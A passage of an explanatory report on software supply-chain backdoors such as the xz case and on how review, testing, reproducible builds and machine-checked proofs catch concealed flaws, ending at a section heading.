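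Version 5.6.0 also had a genuine bug in its ifunc code, which had been crashing programs on Gentoo since 24 February. Jia Tan fixed it properly on 5 March. The bug may have made the Valgrind errors look like the result of an ordinary mistake too. In Braz's experiment, some reviewers looking for a vulnerability also stopped after finding an ordinary bug.

In a thread with the security researcher bontchev, one participant wrote that "we" should have investigated the strange Valgrind errors further and that, though it is easy to say in hindsight, everything around version 5.6.1 should have raised suspicion. A packager who had insisted on knowing why test files could fix a memory error would have been very close to finding the backdoor.

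Automated fuzz testing could not have found it. Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continually fuzzes important open-source programs. In March 2023 Jia Tan changed the settings so that the service sent its bug reports for xz to Jia Tan. In July 2023 Jia Tan also had OSS-Fuzz turn off ifunc, saying it did not work with one of the service's memory checks. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* describes such steps as disabling systems that might discover the attack.

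But the hidden code went only into Debian and Red Hat-style packages, which a fuzzing service has no reason to build. Even in a fuzzed build, the code would have done nothing to cause a crash unless it was inside sshd, and random inputs would never contain a signature from the right key. At most, the July change kept the fuzzer from finding ordinary ifunc bugs that would have drawn attention to that part of the code. Cox says the change may have been innocent on its own.

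**Other developers** nearly ended the attack without knowing about it. On 29 February, someone proposed that systemd load liblzma only when needed, as part of a series of changes to slim it down. Its developers merged the change on 5 March. Once the distributions had adopted it, sshd would no longer have loaded the backdoor. Cox mentions speculation that the attackers hurried because they saw this coming, which might explain some of their mistakes, but nobody has confirmed it.

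**Users** of the pre-release systems saw only a login service that took a little longer and worked a little harder.

### How Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft employee who works on the widely used database PostgreSQL, was running small speed tests and wanted the machine to be quiet so that nothing would disturb the measurements. He saw sshd using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts it was handling failed at once because they used wrong usernames. He explained this on LWN the day he went public, posting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*. His account contradicts a popular version of the story, repeated in FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* (2026), in which he noticed a half-second delay when he logged in.

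He then ran a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, and found that sshd was spending much of its time in liblzma, in code with no function name attached. He recalled an odd Valgrind warning from his automated PostgreSQL tests some weeks earlier, just after he had updated some packages. He timed the logins only after that. A failed login took 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 with the new one.

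The attackers had tried to prevent this kind of investigation. The hidden code tried to detect debugging tools, and it stayed idle if its environment variables suggested that a person had launched sshd from a terminal, so the slowdown disappeared when Freund first started sshd by hand. He cleared those variables, then compared a trace of the processor's steps with the backdoor active against one with it inactive. The slow part was the backdoor's search through sshd's lists of functions for the ones it needed. Freund told the mailing list that he was "*not* a security researcher, nor a reverse engineer".

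Andres Freund reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly the next day. He had first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but he traced the tampering to xz's own releases. He also considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely than Jia Tan's direct involvement, because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

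Freund detected the backdoor solely from the behaviour of a running program, and he read the build file and the script only after he knew that something in liblzma was wrong. He did not need to understand compression or judge whether a patch looked honest. His method also worked on the tarball version, which nobody reading the repository could have seen.

Freund's discovery of the backdoor depended on the attackers being careless. If the backdoor's search had been faster, sshd's processor use would have stayed about normal. If its code had not made a false assumption about memory, Valgrind would not have reported the error that Freund later recalled. Freund said the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". Someone who was not measuring tiny differences in speed would have had little reason to look at sshd.

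He found the backdoor before the compromised versions got beyond distributions' test releases, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. Debian's development version had carried a backdoored release since 26 February, and its testing version since 5 March. Debian's changelog shows that a packager imported 5.6.1 late on 27 March and that the security team reverted it the following afternoon.

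### What has happened since

Some copies of the backdoor are still around. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) reported that it was in 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made system images that people use as a base for their own software. The security company found more than 35 affected images in all, some of which other people had built on top of Debian's. It checked only a small part of the library, and only images based on Debian.

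Binarly asked Debian to remove its container images. Tianon Gravi, a Debian developer quoted by It's FOSS, declined because the images were old development versions that nobody should have used in production and the remaining ways to attack them were "wafer thin". Binarly partly agreed, because an attacker would need the private key, network access to the container and a login service running inside it, which containers usually lack. But it objected to leaving a known backdoor on a public site.

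Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. The Intercept (2024) reported shortly after the disclosure that there was no sign of whether a state, a criminal group or one person was responsible. Early attempts to identify Jia Tan from the time zones in the commits went badly. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Bachmeyer (2024) replied to one analyst who had just found a mistake in his own reading of the timestamps. Collin's notes offer a mundane explanation for some of the oddities. He and Jia Tan sometimes agreed to commit work under each other's names.

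The Australian news outlet The Nightly later reported that the son of a senior Chinese official had claimed responsibility in an online chat. Such a boast is weak evidence, and no one has independently confirmed it. In July 2026, FOSS Force still described the attacker's identity as unknown.

### Did review fail, or did the attacker get around it?

One reading of the xz case is that expert review failed. Anyone could read the code, packagers for several distributions handled it, and the planted files were in a public repository for five weeks. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 developers active in the project during that last phase, and none of them objected.

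The other reading is that no review took place, because the attacker had become the reviewer. The Intercept notes that Jia Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. Jia Tan put the build file straight into a tarball without first adding it to the project's code, then signed the tarball and sent it out. BTW Media similarly argues that the failure was in a chain of decisions about who could become a maintainer, who could publish a release and which files distributors treated as normal.

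The build file, the decisive piece of the backdoor, does not belong in a catch rate because Jia Tan never submitted it for review. Counting it as a miss would be like counting the 2003 change to the Linux kernel's CVS copy, whose author also bypassed reviewers. The 2003 attacker apparently broke into a server, while Jia Tan had been given maintainer access.

Code review was part of how Jia Tan gained people's trust, though. Collin and others read Jia Tan's patches for two years and rightly found them sound. Collin's later rereading, finished in May 2024, confirms that nearly all of that code was good. But good code is weak evidence that its author is trustworthy, since an attacker who can write a backdoor like this one can also write a decent patch. Przymus and Durieux point out that Jia Tan's behaviour was hard to tell from that of an eager volunteer, and that maintainers who treat every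 eager volunteer as a spy will soon lose them all. Schneier on Security also absolves Collin and calls it "a systems problem".

The attacker spent more than a year becoming an xz maintainer, perhaps believing that Collin would catch a backdoor in a stranger's patch. This is some evidence that review was an obstacle. But being a maintainer was also useful for answering awkward bug reports and persuading distributions to update, and an attacker who succeeded with an ordinary patch might never have been found.

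The planted test files were in the repository, where anyone could have looked at them, but they contained nothing a person could read. The altered build file was nearly as unreadable. Wheeler argued that reviewers can safely distrust code they cannot follow, and by that rule both should have failed review. They got through because programmers expect these kinds of file to be unreadable. A legitimate test file for a compression library is a block of meaningless bytes, and legitimate build files of this type are notoriously cryptic. The attacker did not need to write underhanded code because obfuscated code already looked normal in these places. No one tried reading the build file carefully, so it is unknown whether a careful reader would have stopped it. Several distributions and developers have since turned to checks that do not rely on a reader, such as building from the repository instead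 of the tarball.

One part of the attack resembled the flaws that reviewers were given in earlier tests. On 26 February Jia Tan changed a test that decides whether xz can use Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up powers it does not need. The test tries to compile a few lines of C, and the build turns Landlock on if they compile. Jia Tan's version had a stray dot on a line of its own that kept the code from compiling, so builds that used this test always left Landlock out. The change had nothing to do with sshd, and Cox suspects it was groundwork for something else. It was a nearly ideal concealed flaw because it was one character long and easy to explain as a typo.

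Cox notes that the project's history lists Collin as the committer of that change. The attacker could have forged this, but did not do so on many other commits, so Collin probably handled the change and missed the dot. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Velvindron, 2024) shows Collin's correction, titled "Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check". It is dated 30 March, the day after Freund's public warning, by which time Collin knew he was reading the attacker's work.

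## How often are concealed flaws caught, taking the cases together?

The evidence does not support a single catch rate. Real attacks like the one on xz can't be used to calculate one, because undiscovered attacks are missing from the count. The one experiment on unsuspecting maintainers is too small to narrow the range much. The available figures can still help work out what a given catch rate would mean for an attacker who can try more than once.

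### Which attacks become public

Calculating a catch rate from real attacks would require three counts: the flaws that reviewers stopped, the flaws that got in and were later found, and the flaws that got in and are still undiscovered. The third count can't be known, and the first is mostly missing because a maintainer who rejects a plausible-looking bug usually assumes it was a mistake. The public record therefore consists mainly of flaws that got past reviewers, or bypassed them, and were later found.

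Review sometimes catches malicious code without leaving much public record. In *The Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack*, Brandel (2026) recounts a conversation with Bereket Engida, who created Better-Auth, a widely used login library. Engida said that a contributor had repeatedly sent the project malicious code as ordinary proposed changes, and that none of it got in. How many other maintainers have rejected such changes without reporting them publicly is unknown.

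Failures stay hidden for a different reason, which is that nobody has found the flaw. In *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons*, Schneier (2001) discussed a backdoor that had existed for years before one programmer found it. Without him, Schneier wrote, "maybe we would still not know about it". Kokkonis and colleagues write that known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review". That may be a fair summary of the known attempts, but an attempt that nothing has stopped would probably not be among them.

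The underhanded-code contests have the opposite filter. Their published entries are mostly the ones that judges admired, so they overrepresent well-hidden flaws.

Averages from known cases will tend to understate how long backdoors go undetected, because they leave out backdoors that haven't been found yet. A list made today would include a backdoor planted in 2020 and found within a week, but not one planted the same year that will take ten years to find.

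### Other real insertions

In 1994, programmers at Borland wrote a fixed username and password, "politically" and "correct", into the company's InterBase database software. Anyone who knew them could get into any InterBase database, and customers could not remove the account. *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, confirms that Borland's own maintainers put it there. Shankland (2001), in *Security hole found in Borland database*, quotes InterBase's founder, who had left by then, calling it an innocent addition that let one part of the program communicate with another.

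Borland published the source code of its InterBase database in July 2000. On 18 December, a programmer on Firebird, an independent version of the database, found a backdoor account in it. The code labelled the password `LOCKSMITH_PASSWORD`, and ten source files referred to the account. It is not strictly a concealed flaw, since Borland's programmers apparently made no effort to disguise it in the code. It still lasted about six years, including five months after the code was published.

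Juniper Networks had a much better-hidden backdoor in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices, which companies use to encrypt traffic between offices. In December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) compared dozens of versions of ScreenOS to reconstruct what had happened. By August 2012 somebody had replaced a constant in the generator that produces random numbers for encryption, and by April 2013 somebody had added a fixed administrator password.

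Whoever chooses that constant can keep a matching secret number, use it to predict the generator's output, and decrypt other people's connections. Nobody can tell from the constant whether such a number exists. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test so the test would still pass. The output looked as random as before, and Checkoway and colleagues conclude that no testing or measurement could have revealed the change. A programmer comparing the two versions would have seen one random-looking number replaced by another.

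Juniper had a good reason to check the constant in 2013, when newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency had apparently weakened this kind of generator. The company responded with an article telling customers that it used its own constant. By then, ScreenOS had shipped with the intruder's constant for more than a year. Juniper declined to give further details about the break-in, so outsiders do not know what prompted the 2015 review or whether earlier reviews had missed the change.

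The shortest-lived insertion was a backdoor in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. On 28 March 2021 somebody added it to PHP's official repository under the name of the language's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, with a message about fixing a typo. The maintainer Nikita Popov removed it. Seven hours later the same code reappeared under Popov's name, and another maintainer removed it. According to PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021), the code was gone within 12 hours and never reached a release.

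WeLiveSecurity (2021) reports that the developers noticed the first commit in a routine review of code already committed. The attacker had bypassed review before acceptance, though it's unclear how. Popov (2021), in *Changes to Git commit workflow*, blamed a break-in to the project's server, but withdrew that explanation nine days later in an update reproduced in *PHP's Git Server Compromised* (2021).

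Routine reading caught the PHP backdoor, but this one was easy to catch. PHP.Watch says that the backdoor "wasn't really trying to disguise itself", and daniel.haxx.se's *HOWTO backdoor curl* (2021) also calls it obvious. The backdoor ran whatever code a visitor sent in a misspelled field of a web request, and an odd note in the code mentioned Zerodium, a company that buys security flaws.

A more worrying case for reviewers is ETHcode, an add-on that smart contract developers use with a popular code editor. Nobody had updated it for months when, on 17 June 2025, an account created that day offered to modernise it in 43 commits that changed about 4,000 lines. A member of the ETHcode team and Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, both reviewed the code. They asked for minor changes and found nothing suspicious.

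According to the security company ReversingLabs, two of the 4,000 lines were malicious. One made the add-on install an outside package called `keythereum-utils`, a name chosen to resemble `keythereum`, which the project already used. The other loaded the new package. The package's code, which was not part of the proposed change, was obfuscated and downloaded another program from the internet. ReversingLabs found the problem by scanning the released add-on, which had nearly 6,000 installs. The add-on was gone from Microsoft's marketplace by 26 June.

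ETHcode is the clearest real example here of a disguised change reaching reviewers who had no reason to expect one, which the experiments with planted flaws could not reproduce. The reviewers missed it, though they could have caught it without special skill by opening the new package, where the unreadable code would have been a strong warning. But they had 4,000 other lines to read, and a helper package with a familiar name does not look suspicious.

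Other attackers don't submit anything for review. Anchor's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor in All of Them* (2026), by the founder of a website-hosting company, describes a buyer known only as Kris who paid a six-figure sum for more than 30 free plugins for WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and for the right to publish updates to them. The buyer's first update, on 8 August 2025, added 191 lines, including a backdoor, but its note mentioned only a compatibility check. WordPress.org does not review a plugin again when it changes hands.

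The backdoor stayed inactive for eight months. On 5 and 6 April 2026 it began sending malicious code to websites, and WordPress.org closed 31 of the seller's former plugins on 7 April. Later that month, after security alerts on a dozen sites, the same investigator found a backdoor in Quick Page/Post Redirect, a plugin with more than 70,000 active installations. Constantinescu (2026) reports in *Popular WordPress redirect plugin found with years-old backdoor* that the code came from versions distributed years earlier. It is unclear whether the plugin's developer or an intruder inserted it.

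| Insertion | Time until discovery | Did someone else review it before acceptance? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBase password | About 6 years | Unknown | A programmer working on the newly published source |
| Juniper constant | More than 3 years | Unknown | Internal code review |
| Juniper password | More than 2½ years | Unknown | The same review |
| PHP commits | Hours | No | Maintainers reading new commits |
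| xz backdoor | About 5 weeks | No | Unexplained processor use |
| ETHcode package | At most 9 days | Yes, a person and an AI tool | A scan of the released add-on |
| WordPress plugin portfolio | 8 months | Apparently not | Found after the attacker began using it |
| Quick Page/Post Redirect | Years | Unknown | Security alerts on customers' sites |

People found four of these eight insertions by reading code, but only after the code had become part of the product. Reading can evidently uncover a backdoor years later, once somebody has a reason to look. The catch rate concerns review before acceptance, and for that the table shows one clear attempt and one clear miss. The unknown number of changes that Engida turned away count as catches.

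Review of proposed changes may be irrelevant to most known attacks. The *Supply-Chain Attack Compendium*, an online list with entries as recent as May 2026, sorts 216 attacks by where the malicious code entered, with 155 in the distribution of finished software and 27 in the source code. These counts depend on which attacks were chosen for the list, and even some of the 27 may have involved stolen accounts.

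### What three catches out of three can show

The Minnesota experiment avoids the selection problem, because outsiders know how many working flaws the researchers sent to unsuspecting reviewers, apart from one dispute. Maintainers stopped all three. A perfect score on three attempts is compatible with a wide range of true catch rates. The usual 95% interval extends down to the rate *r* at which three catches in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

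*r* × *r* × *r* = 0.025, so *r* ≈ 0.29

The interval runs from about 29% to 100%. A kernel developer denied that one of the patches contained a use-after-free. If the developer was right, there were only two working flaws, and the lower end falls to about 16%.

The kernel's measured catch rate for accidental use-after-free bugs was 56.6%. At that rate, maintainers would stop all three concealed flaws about 18% of the time, so the experiment does not show that they catch planted flaws more often than ordinary mistakes. It is some evidence against a rate as low as 19.4%, the figure for concurrency bugs, because at that rate they would stop all three less than 1% of the time.

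Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the three patches as a random sample of attacks. The same two researchers wrote all three within two weeks, and one of them resembled a mistake that the reviewer remembered. Showing that review is reliable would take a much larger test. Reviewers would have to stop about 35 concealed flaws in a row to put the lower end of the interval at 90%.

The kernel developer Al Viro made a related complaint in a comment under Corbet's article on the affair. He thought research into what makes maintainers review patches loosely would be very valuable, but only with a real experimental design and decent-sized datasets. He had already objected, in Viro (2021), *Rethinking the acceptance policy for "trivial" patches*, that the researchers hadn't published a list of their commits after the experiment.

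Pooling the Minnesota result with the other tests would not give a useful overall rate, because the average would mostly reflect how many of each kind of test people ran. Students at Rice found about 80% of hacks when they knew a system was rigged, while online reviewers without a warning found between 3% and 65% of undisguised flaws.

### What a catch rate means for repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If reviewers catch each attempt independently with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − *r*ⁿ. With a catch rate of 56.6% and three attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.566³, or about 82%.

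Other attackers need every attempt to succeed, for instance because a single catch would expose them. The probability that all *n* insertions survive is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For five insertions at a catch rate of 56.6%, that is 0.434⁵, or about 1.5%.

| Catch rate per attempt | At least one of three gets in | At least one of ten gets in | All of five get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (invented, for comparison) | 27% | 65% | 0.001% |
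| 56.6% (honest use-after-free bugs overall) | 82% | 99.7% | 1.5% |
| 19.4% (honest concurrency bugs) | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | 34% |

A project that stops nine out of ten concealed flaws would have an excellent record by the standards of any test described so far. An attacker who could make ten attempts without penalty would still probably get at least one flaw past it, but the project would almost certainly stop an attacker who needed five insertions in a row to survive.

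It is reasonable to assume that a failed attempt carries no penalty for a stranger who sends patches to open-source projects from disposable accounts. Maintainers rejected a flawed patch from "James Bond" and then gave his next patch a normal review. The ETHcode attacker used an account less than a day old. In the PHP case, the developers recognised the first commit as an attack, and the attacker tried again under another name.

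The assumption that one catch ends the attack fits people with something to lose, such as an employee who would be fired or a maintainer who, like Jia Tan, has spent years earning trust. The xz backdoor also needed several parts in place together, so an attacker who had to get each one past an independent reviewer would have faced the much worse odds in the last column. Jia Tan avoided most of that difficulty by becoming a maintainer.

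Many attackers can try again after a reviewer catches a flaw, because the reviewer may take it for an honest mistake. Suppose that reviewers catch 56.6% of attempts but suspect an attack in only one catch out of five (an invented share). On each attempt, the flaw then gets in 43.4% of the time, the author is exposed about 11.3% of the time, and otherwise the author can try again. An author who keeps trying has a chance of 43.4 ÷ (43.4 + 11.3), or about 79%, of getting a flaw in before being exposed. If every catch exposed the author, the chance would be 43.4%.

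These calculations all assume that attempts are independent, but they are not. Reviewers remember past mistakes, as Jiri Slaby did with the console patch. Attackers also learn from rejections and can fix whatever gave the last patch away. These effects work in opposite directions, and no data show which is larger.

Differences between reviewers also affect an attacker's chances. Suppose half of a project's reviewers catch 90% of concealed flaws and the other half catch 23.2%, for an average of 56.6%. If an attacker's patches all go to the same reviewer, and the attacker doesn't know which kind, the chance of getting at least one of three past review is 63%, compared with 82% if every reviewer caught 56.6%. But the chance of getting all of five through rises from 1.5% to 13%, almost always because the reviewer was a weak one. An attacker who can find out which reviewers are weak has a better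 chance of achieving either result.

A flaw that survives review can still be caught later, because finding another one can lead people to re-examine everything else from the same source. Kernel developers did this with the University of Minnesota's patches, and WordPress.org did it when it closed 31 plugins in a day. Planting more flaws therefore gives an attacker more chances to succeed, but also makes it more likely that someone will find one and look for the others.

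### Are concealed flaws harder to catch than honest ones?

Concealed flaws are probably caught less often than the 56.6% average for all kinds of flaws, mainly because an attacker can choose the kind that reviewers are worst at catching. If concealed concurrency bugs are as hard to spot as accidental ones, reviewers would catch roughly 19.4% of them. Attackers can also run the project's own tools on the patch before sending it, and write a message that draws attention elsewhere.

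Whether a flaw is deliberate may make no difference to how often reviewers catch it. When a reader of Corbet's article argued that projects should learn to detect malicious contributions, Viro asked for evidence that malicious intent gives a patch any recognisable features. In the mailing-list thread, Christoph Hellwig, another kernel developer, wrote that in this area malice is "almost indistinguishable from normal incompetence". Unlike Viro, he thought the study was long overdue.

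Viro's point seems right for a single patch. If an honest beginner and an attacker send the same lines with the same message, from accounts that look alike, a reviewer is equally likely to catch either. Catch rates for honest bugs are therefore useful, provided they are broken down by type, because honest and deliberate flaws differ in how often each type occurs.

This reasoning has limits, because attackers have constraints that honest programmers do not. They have to put the flaw somewhere they can reach and use it. A concurrency bug that depends on unlucky timing, for example, may be hard to notice but also hard to exploit reliably. Attackers also need a believable reason for the change, which the useless check in the 2003 Linux attempt lacked.

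Viro's challenge is also easier to meet for explicit backdoors. Reviewers can infer intent from code like the PHP commits, because nobody writes such code by accident. An author who wants deniability has to use what looks like an ordinary bug instead. Nobody has directly compared detection rates by giving the same reviewers concealed and honest flaws of the same type without telling them which were which.

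The question can be hard to answer even with hindsight, as it is for Juniper's software. Long before the intruder changed the constant, a release in October 2008 introduced four changes that together let anyone with the secret number for Juniper's original constant decrypt connections. The company adopted the suspect generator, made the software draw on it at every use, and lengthened a random number that each device sends unencrypted, which revealed more of the generator's output. It also rewrote a loop in a way that skipped a second generator meant to scramble the result.

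Another function always set the loop's counter to a value that kept the loop from running. Several experienced researchers knew that the routine probably had a bug but didn't see this until a peer, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing that the second generator never ran.

As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made all four changes. Each was necessary for the attack, which looks suspicious, but each could also be an ordinary design choice or mistake. The researchers could not tell from the software how the combination came about, and suggested that Juniper's version history, internal email and engineers' memories might explain it.

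## What makes hidden flaws easier to catch?

A project can keep out a flaw like Juniper's without determining whether it was deliberate. For example, it can ban the constructions in which flaws tend to hide and reject any patch that uses them. Wheeler found no evidence that anyone had measured how well such rules work against underhanded code, so in his 2020 study he tested some on the programs he had collected.

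### Five rules against forty rigged programs

Wheeler lists fifteen countermeasures. Careful programmers already use most of them, including colouring code in the editor, testing it widely, and running static analysis tools, which search source code for known kinds of mistake. A few take more work, such as moving to a programming language with fewer error-prone features.

For the trial he used the vote-counting programs from Horn's 2004 contest. One of the 41 contained no attack, which left 40. He chose five countermeasures:

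- Run the program under AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports any use of memory outside the space the program has set aside.
- Allow `#define`, a C feature that swaps one piece of text for another before compilation, only where nothing else will do, and only with names in capitals.
- Forbid names that look like numbers, such as a lowercase l.
- Use syntax colouring, and reformat the code so that no line can start as a comment and end as live code.
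- Turn on a long list of warnings in gcc, a widely used C compiler.

By Wheeler's count, at least one of the five would have caught 30 of the 40 programs, or 75%. Another program should have triggered a gcc warning about misleading indentation, but didn't because of a compiler bug, which he reported. He judged that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a reviewer, which leaves three programs, or 7.5%. One of those checks twice for a lowercase n in a vote, when it should check for n and then N.

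Ordinary testing could have caught those three. They were among the 31 of the 40 programs that miscounted on any day, and Wheeler notes that good tests could expose such programs. The other nine cheated only on election day. A project that enforced the five rules and ran a thorough mock election would have been left with two programs, both of which Wheeler found suspicious. One was his own entry, which ran different code on election day.

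Wheeler chose the rules after studying these attacks, so the 75% does not predict how often they would catch new ones. He acknowledges this and says he only wanted to show that simple measures can often detect underhanded code. He also ran only the compiler, and judged from the code whether the other four rules would have helped. This favors AddressSanitizer, which reports only errors that occur during a test run. In one entry, the error depends on "second" being longer than "first" or "third" in a written-out date, so a test on the third of the month would have missed it.

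The programs were also short and old, and the entrants had no reason to try to evade these rules. Every program contained a deliberate attack, so the trial could not show how much honest code the rules would reject. Many entries set off warnings unrelated to the attack, which Wheeler did not count because a developer could fix their cause and leave the attack in place.

Better-hidden flaws would get past the five rules. Åkesson's scoring file reads 1,000 four-byte numbers from a list that occupies 8,000 bytes, so it stays within the list's memory and AddressSanitizer would report nothing. gcc has an option, missing from Wheeler's set, that warns when a file defines a shared function without first reading its declaration. That option would probably have flagged the missing header, but it is easy to name the right warning after someone has explained the trick.

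The 2003 attempt on Linux would also have avoided the warnings because of its extra parentheses. Wheeler still values the rule that programmers must add these parentheses, since they show reviewers where to look closely.

Practice may also help. Wheeler found the attacks easier to spot as he worked through the samples. They ran roughly from hardest to easiest, which could explain the improvement, but he suspects that reading underhanded code also teaches people to recognise it. He suggests training reviewers on such samples.

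### Changing the language

A programming language's design can prevent some flaws for everyone who uses it. Java requires a condition to be a boolean value, so its compiler would have rejected the line that gave the 2003 intruder root access. Java also prevents most of the memory errors that C entrants relied on.

Solidity's developers changed their language in response to its contest, but one common trick was harder to block than reused names. A sender can transfer money to a Solidity contract without triggering the code that would record the payment, so a contract that relies on its own bookkeeping gets its balance wrong. The developers said this was difficult to fix by changing the language. Wheeler concludes from their experience that the developers could expose many attacks, make others harder to exploit, and document what reviewers should look for in the rest.

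Some C compilers offer an easier alternative through options that give a fixed meaning to constructions the language leaves undefined. The Linux kernel uses several of these options, partly because a compiler once deleted a safety check without warning, even though a reviewer could see the check in the source, much as in Leurent's contest entry.

A better programming language does not help with flaws in a program's logic. The Rice students wrote their voting-machine hacks in Java, and the one that gave Ann and Anna a single entry in the vote table was valid Java.

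### Running the program

Fuzzing looks for crashes, but many concealed flaws don't cause any. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how the software should work, and notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Programmers can write some of those rules into the code as assertions, which are lines that stop the program if a stated condition is false. Wheeler recommends fuzzing with assertions in place. For example, a vote counter could assert that the candidates' totals add up to the number of ballots. That would expose a program that loses votes, but not one that moves them from one candidate to another.

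Test coverage, the share of the code that tests run, also helps. A backdoor with a secret trigger contains code that ordinary tests never reach, and a coverage report lists that code. Wheeler remarks that full coverage would easily have exposed his election-day entry. In real projects the list is long, because tests also seldom reach legitimate code that handles rare errors.

Freund found the xz backdoor by measuring processor use. A Linux distribution could routinely compare each new release's processor use with the previous release's and look into any large increase.

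### Comparing what ships with what people reviewed

Review protects users only if they receive the code that reviewers read. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, byte for byte. Several people can then build a program independently and compare results. If somebody has tampered with one build machine, its file will not match the others.

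Reproducible builds alone would not have caught the xz backdoor, because every packager started from the same altered tarball and would have built the same backdoored library. Catching it required comparing the tarball with the repository. It would have been better to ignore the tarball and generate the build files from the repository, so that the altered build file had no effect.

The nightly job that caught the 2003 change to Linux applied the same idea to source code. Comparison does not require a skilled reader or any suspicion of the author, so it is a good defence against attackers who bypass review. It does not stop attackers who go through review. For example, a build of ETHcode from its public repository would have included the malicious package.

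Getting two builds to match is mostly tedious engineering. Compilers and packaging tools often put dates or folder names into their output, and projects have to remove these first.

### A second maintainer

If xz had required a second person to approve every commit and release, Jia Tan would have had to show Collin the test files and the altered build file. Collin might have approved them, as he apparently approved the sabotaged Landlock test. But Jia Tan would have had to risk Collin noticing the backdoor, and could not have added a file to the tarball that nobody else had seen.

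The second maintainer has to be independent, which is hard to check. Whoever was behind Jia Tan probably also invented several of the users who complained to Collin, and could have invented another helpful volunteer. Small projects also often have nobody to ask, and the attacker got in because Collin needed a second maintainer.

### Arguments that a reviewer can check

A written argument that a small program is correct gives reviewers a list of claims to check against the code, and a line that supports none of those claims stands out. Yee and Wagner gave all the Pvote reviewers such a document, so their experiment cannot show how much it helped.

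A written argument for Juniper's constant could have made its alteration easier to catch. If Juniper had published a way to calculate the constant from a well-known text, anyone could have repeated the calculation and noticed that the altered value didn't match.

But a dishonest author can write a persuasive document as well as persuasive code, as Åkesson did for his warhead program.

A machine-checked proof replaces the prose with an argument that a computer can verify. Somebody writes a specification, which states mathematically what the program must do, and a model of how the program runs. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the modelled program meets the specification on every input covered, and a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observes that the checker is a small, verified program, so it is virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past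 it. Proof is the strongest of these defences because a reviewer can accept one from someone they do not trust.

The drawback of formal verification has been the labour it takes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C and a proof that the code does exactly what its specification says. Experts spent years on the specification before any proof was useful.

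### What 123 verified libraries have and have not ruled out

AI has greatly reduced that labour. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Anthropic collaborated with the company Theorem on the work.

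Each library already had fuzz tests, which exercise it through particular entry points. Anthropic and Theorem turned those tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and establish that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing tests only a sample of those inputs.

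The proofs are far too long for anyone to read, but nobody needs to, because the checker verifies them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts them at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

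How much a proof does against concealed flaws depends on what it establishes:

| What the proof establishes | Concealed flaws it rules out | Concealed flaws it leaves room for |
|---|---|---|
| No crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes | A use-after-free that those inputs can reach | Miscounted votes, a readable redaction, a secret password |
| Compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original | Damage to files that the program compressed itself | Wrong output for a compressed file that somebody made by hand |
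| The code does exactly what a full specification says | Any departure from the specification | A flaw in the specification, or hardware that differs from the model |

The 123 proofs are of the first kind. They would not catch the flaws in most of the contest-winning programs, which run without crashing but give a wrong answer or one that reveals information. In the same project, Claude proved a much stronger result, that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard.

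According to OpenNET, the proofs don't cover concurrency (programs that do several things at once), dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts), or abnormal behaviour by real hardware. Flaws have hidden in the first two areas before. Kernel reviewers caught concurrency bugs least often, and the xz backdoor reached sshd through a shared library.

The proofs also concern code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few ordinary computers use. The xz backdoor went only into packages for 64-bit PCs, so a correct proof about liblzma compiled for RISC-V would not have covered the copy that people installed.

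The gap for PCs is narrowing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a complete run of a 64-bit PC program under Linux. That program was statically linked, meaning its libraries were built into it, so the proof still does not cover the route the xz attacker took.

### Where a flaw can hide from a proof

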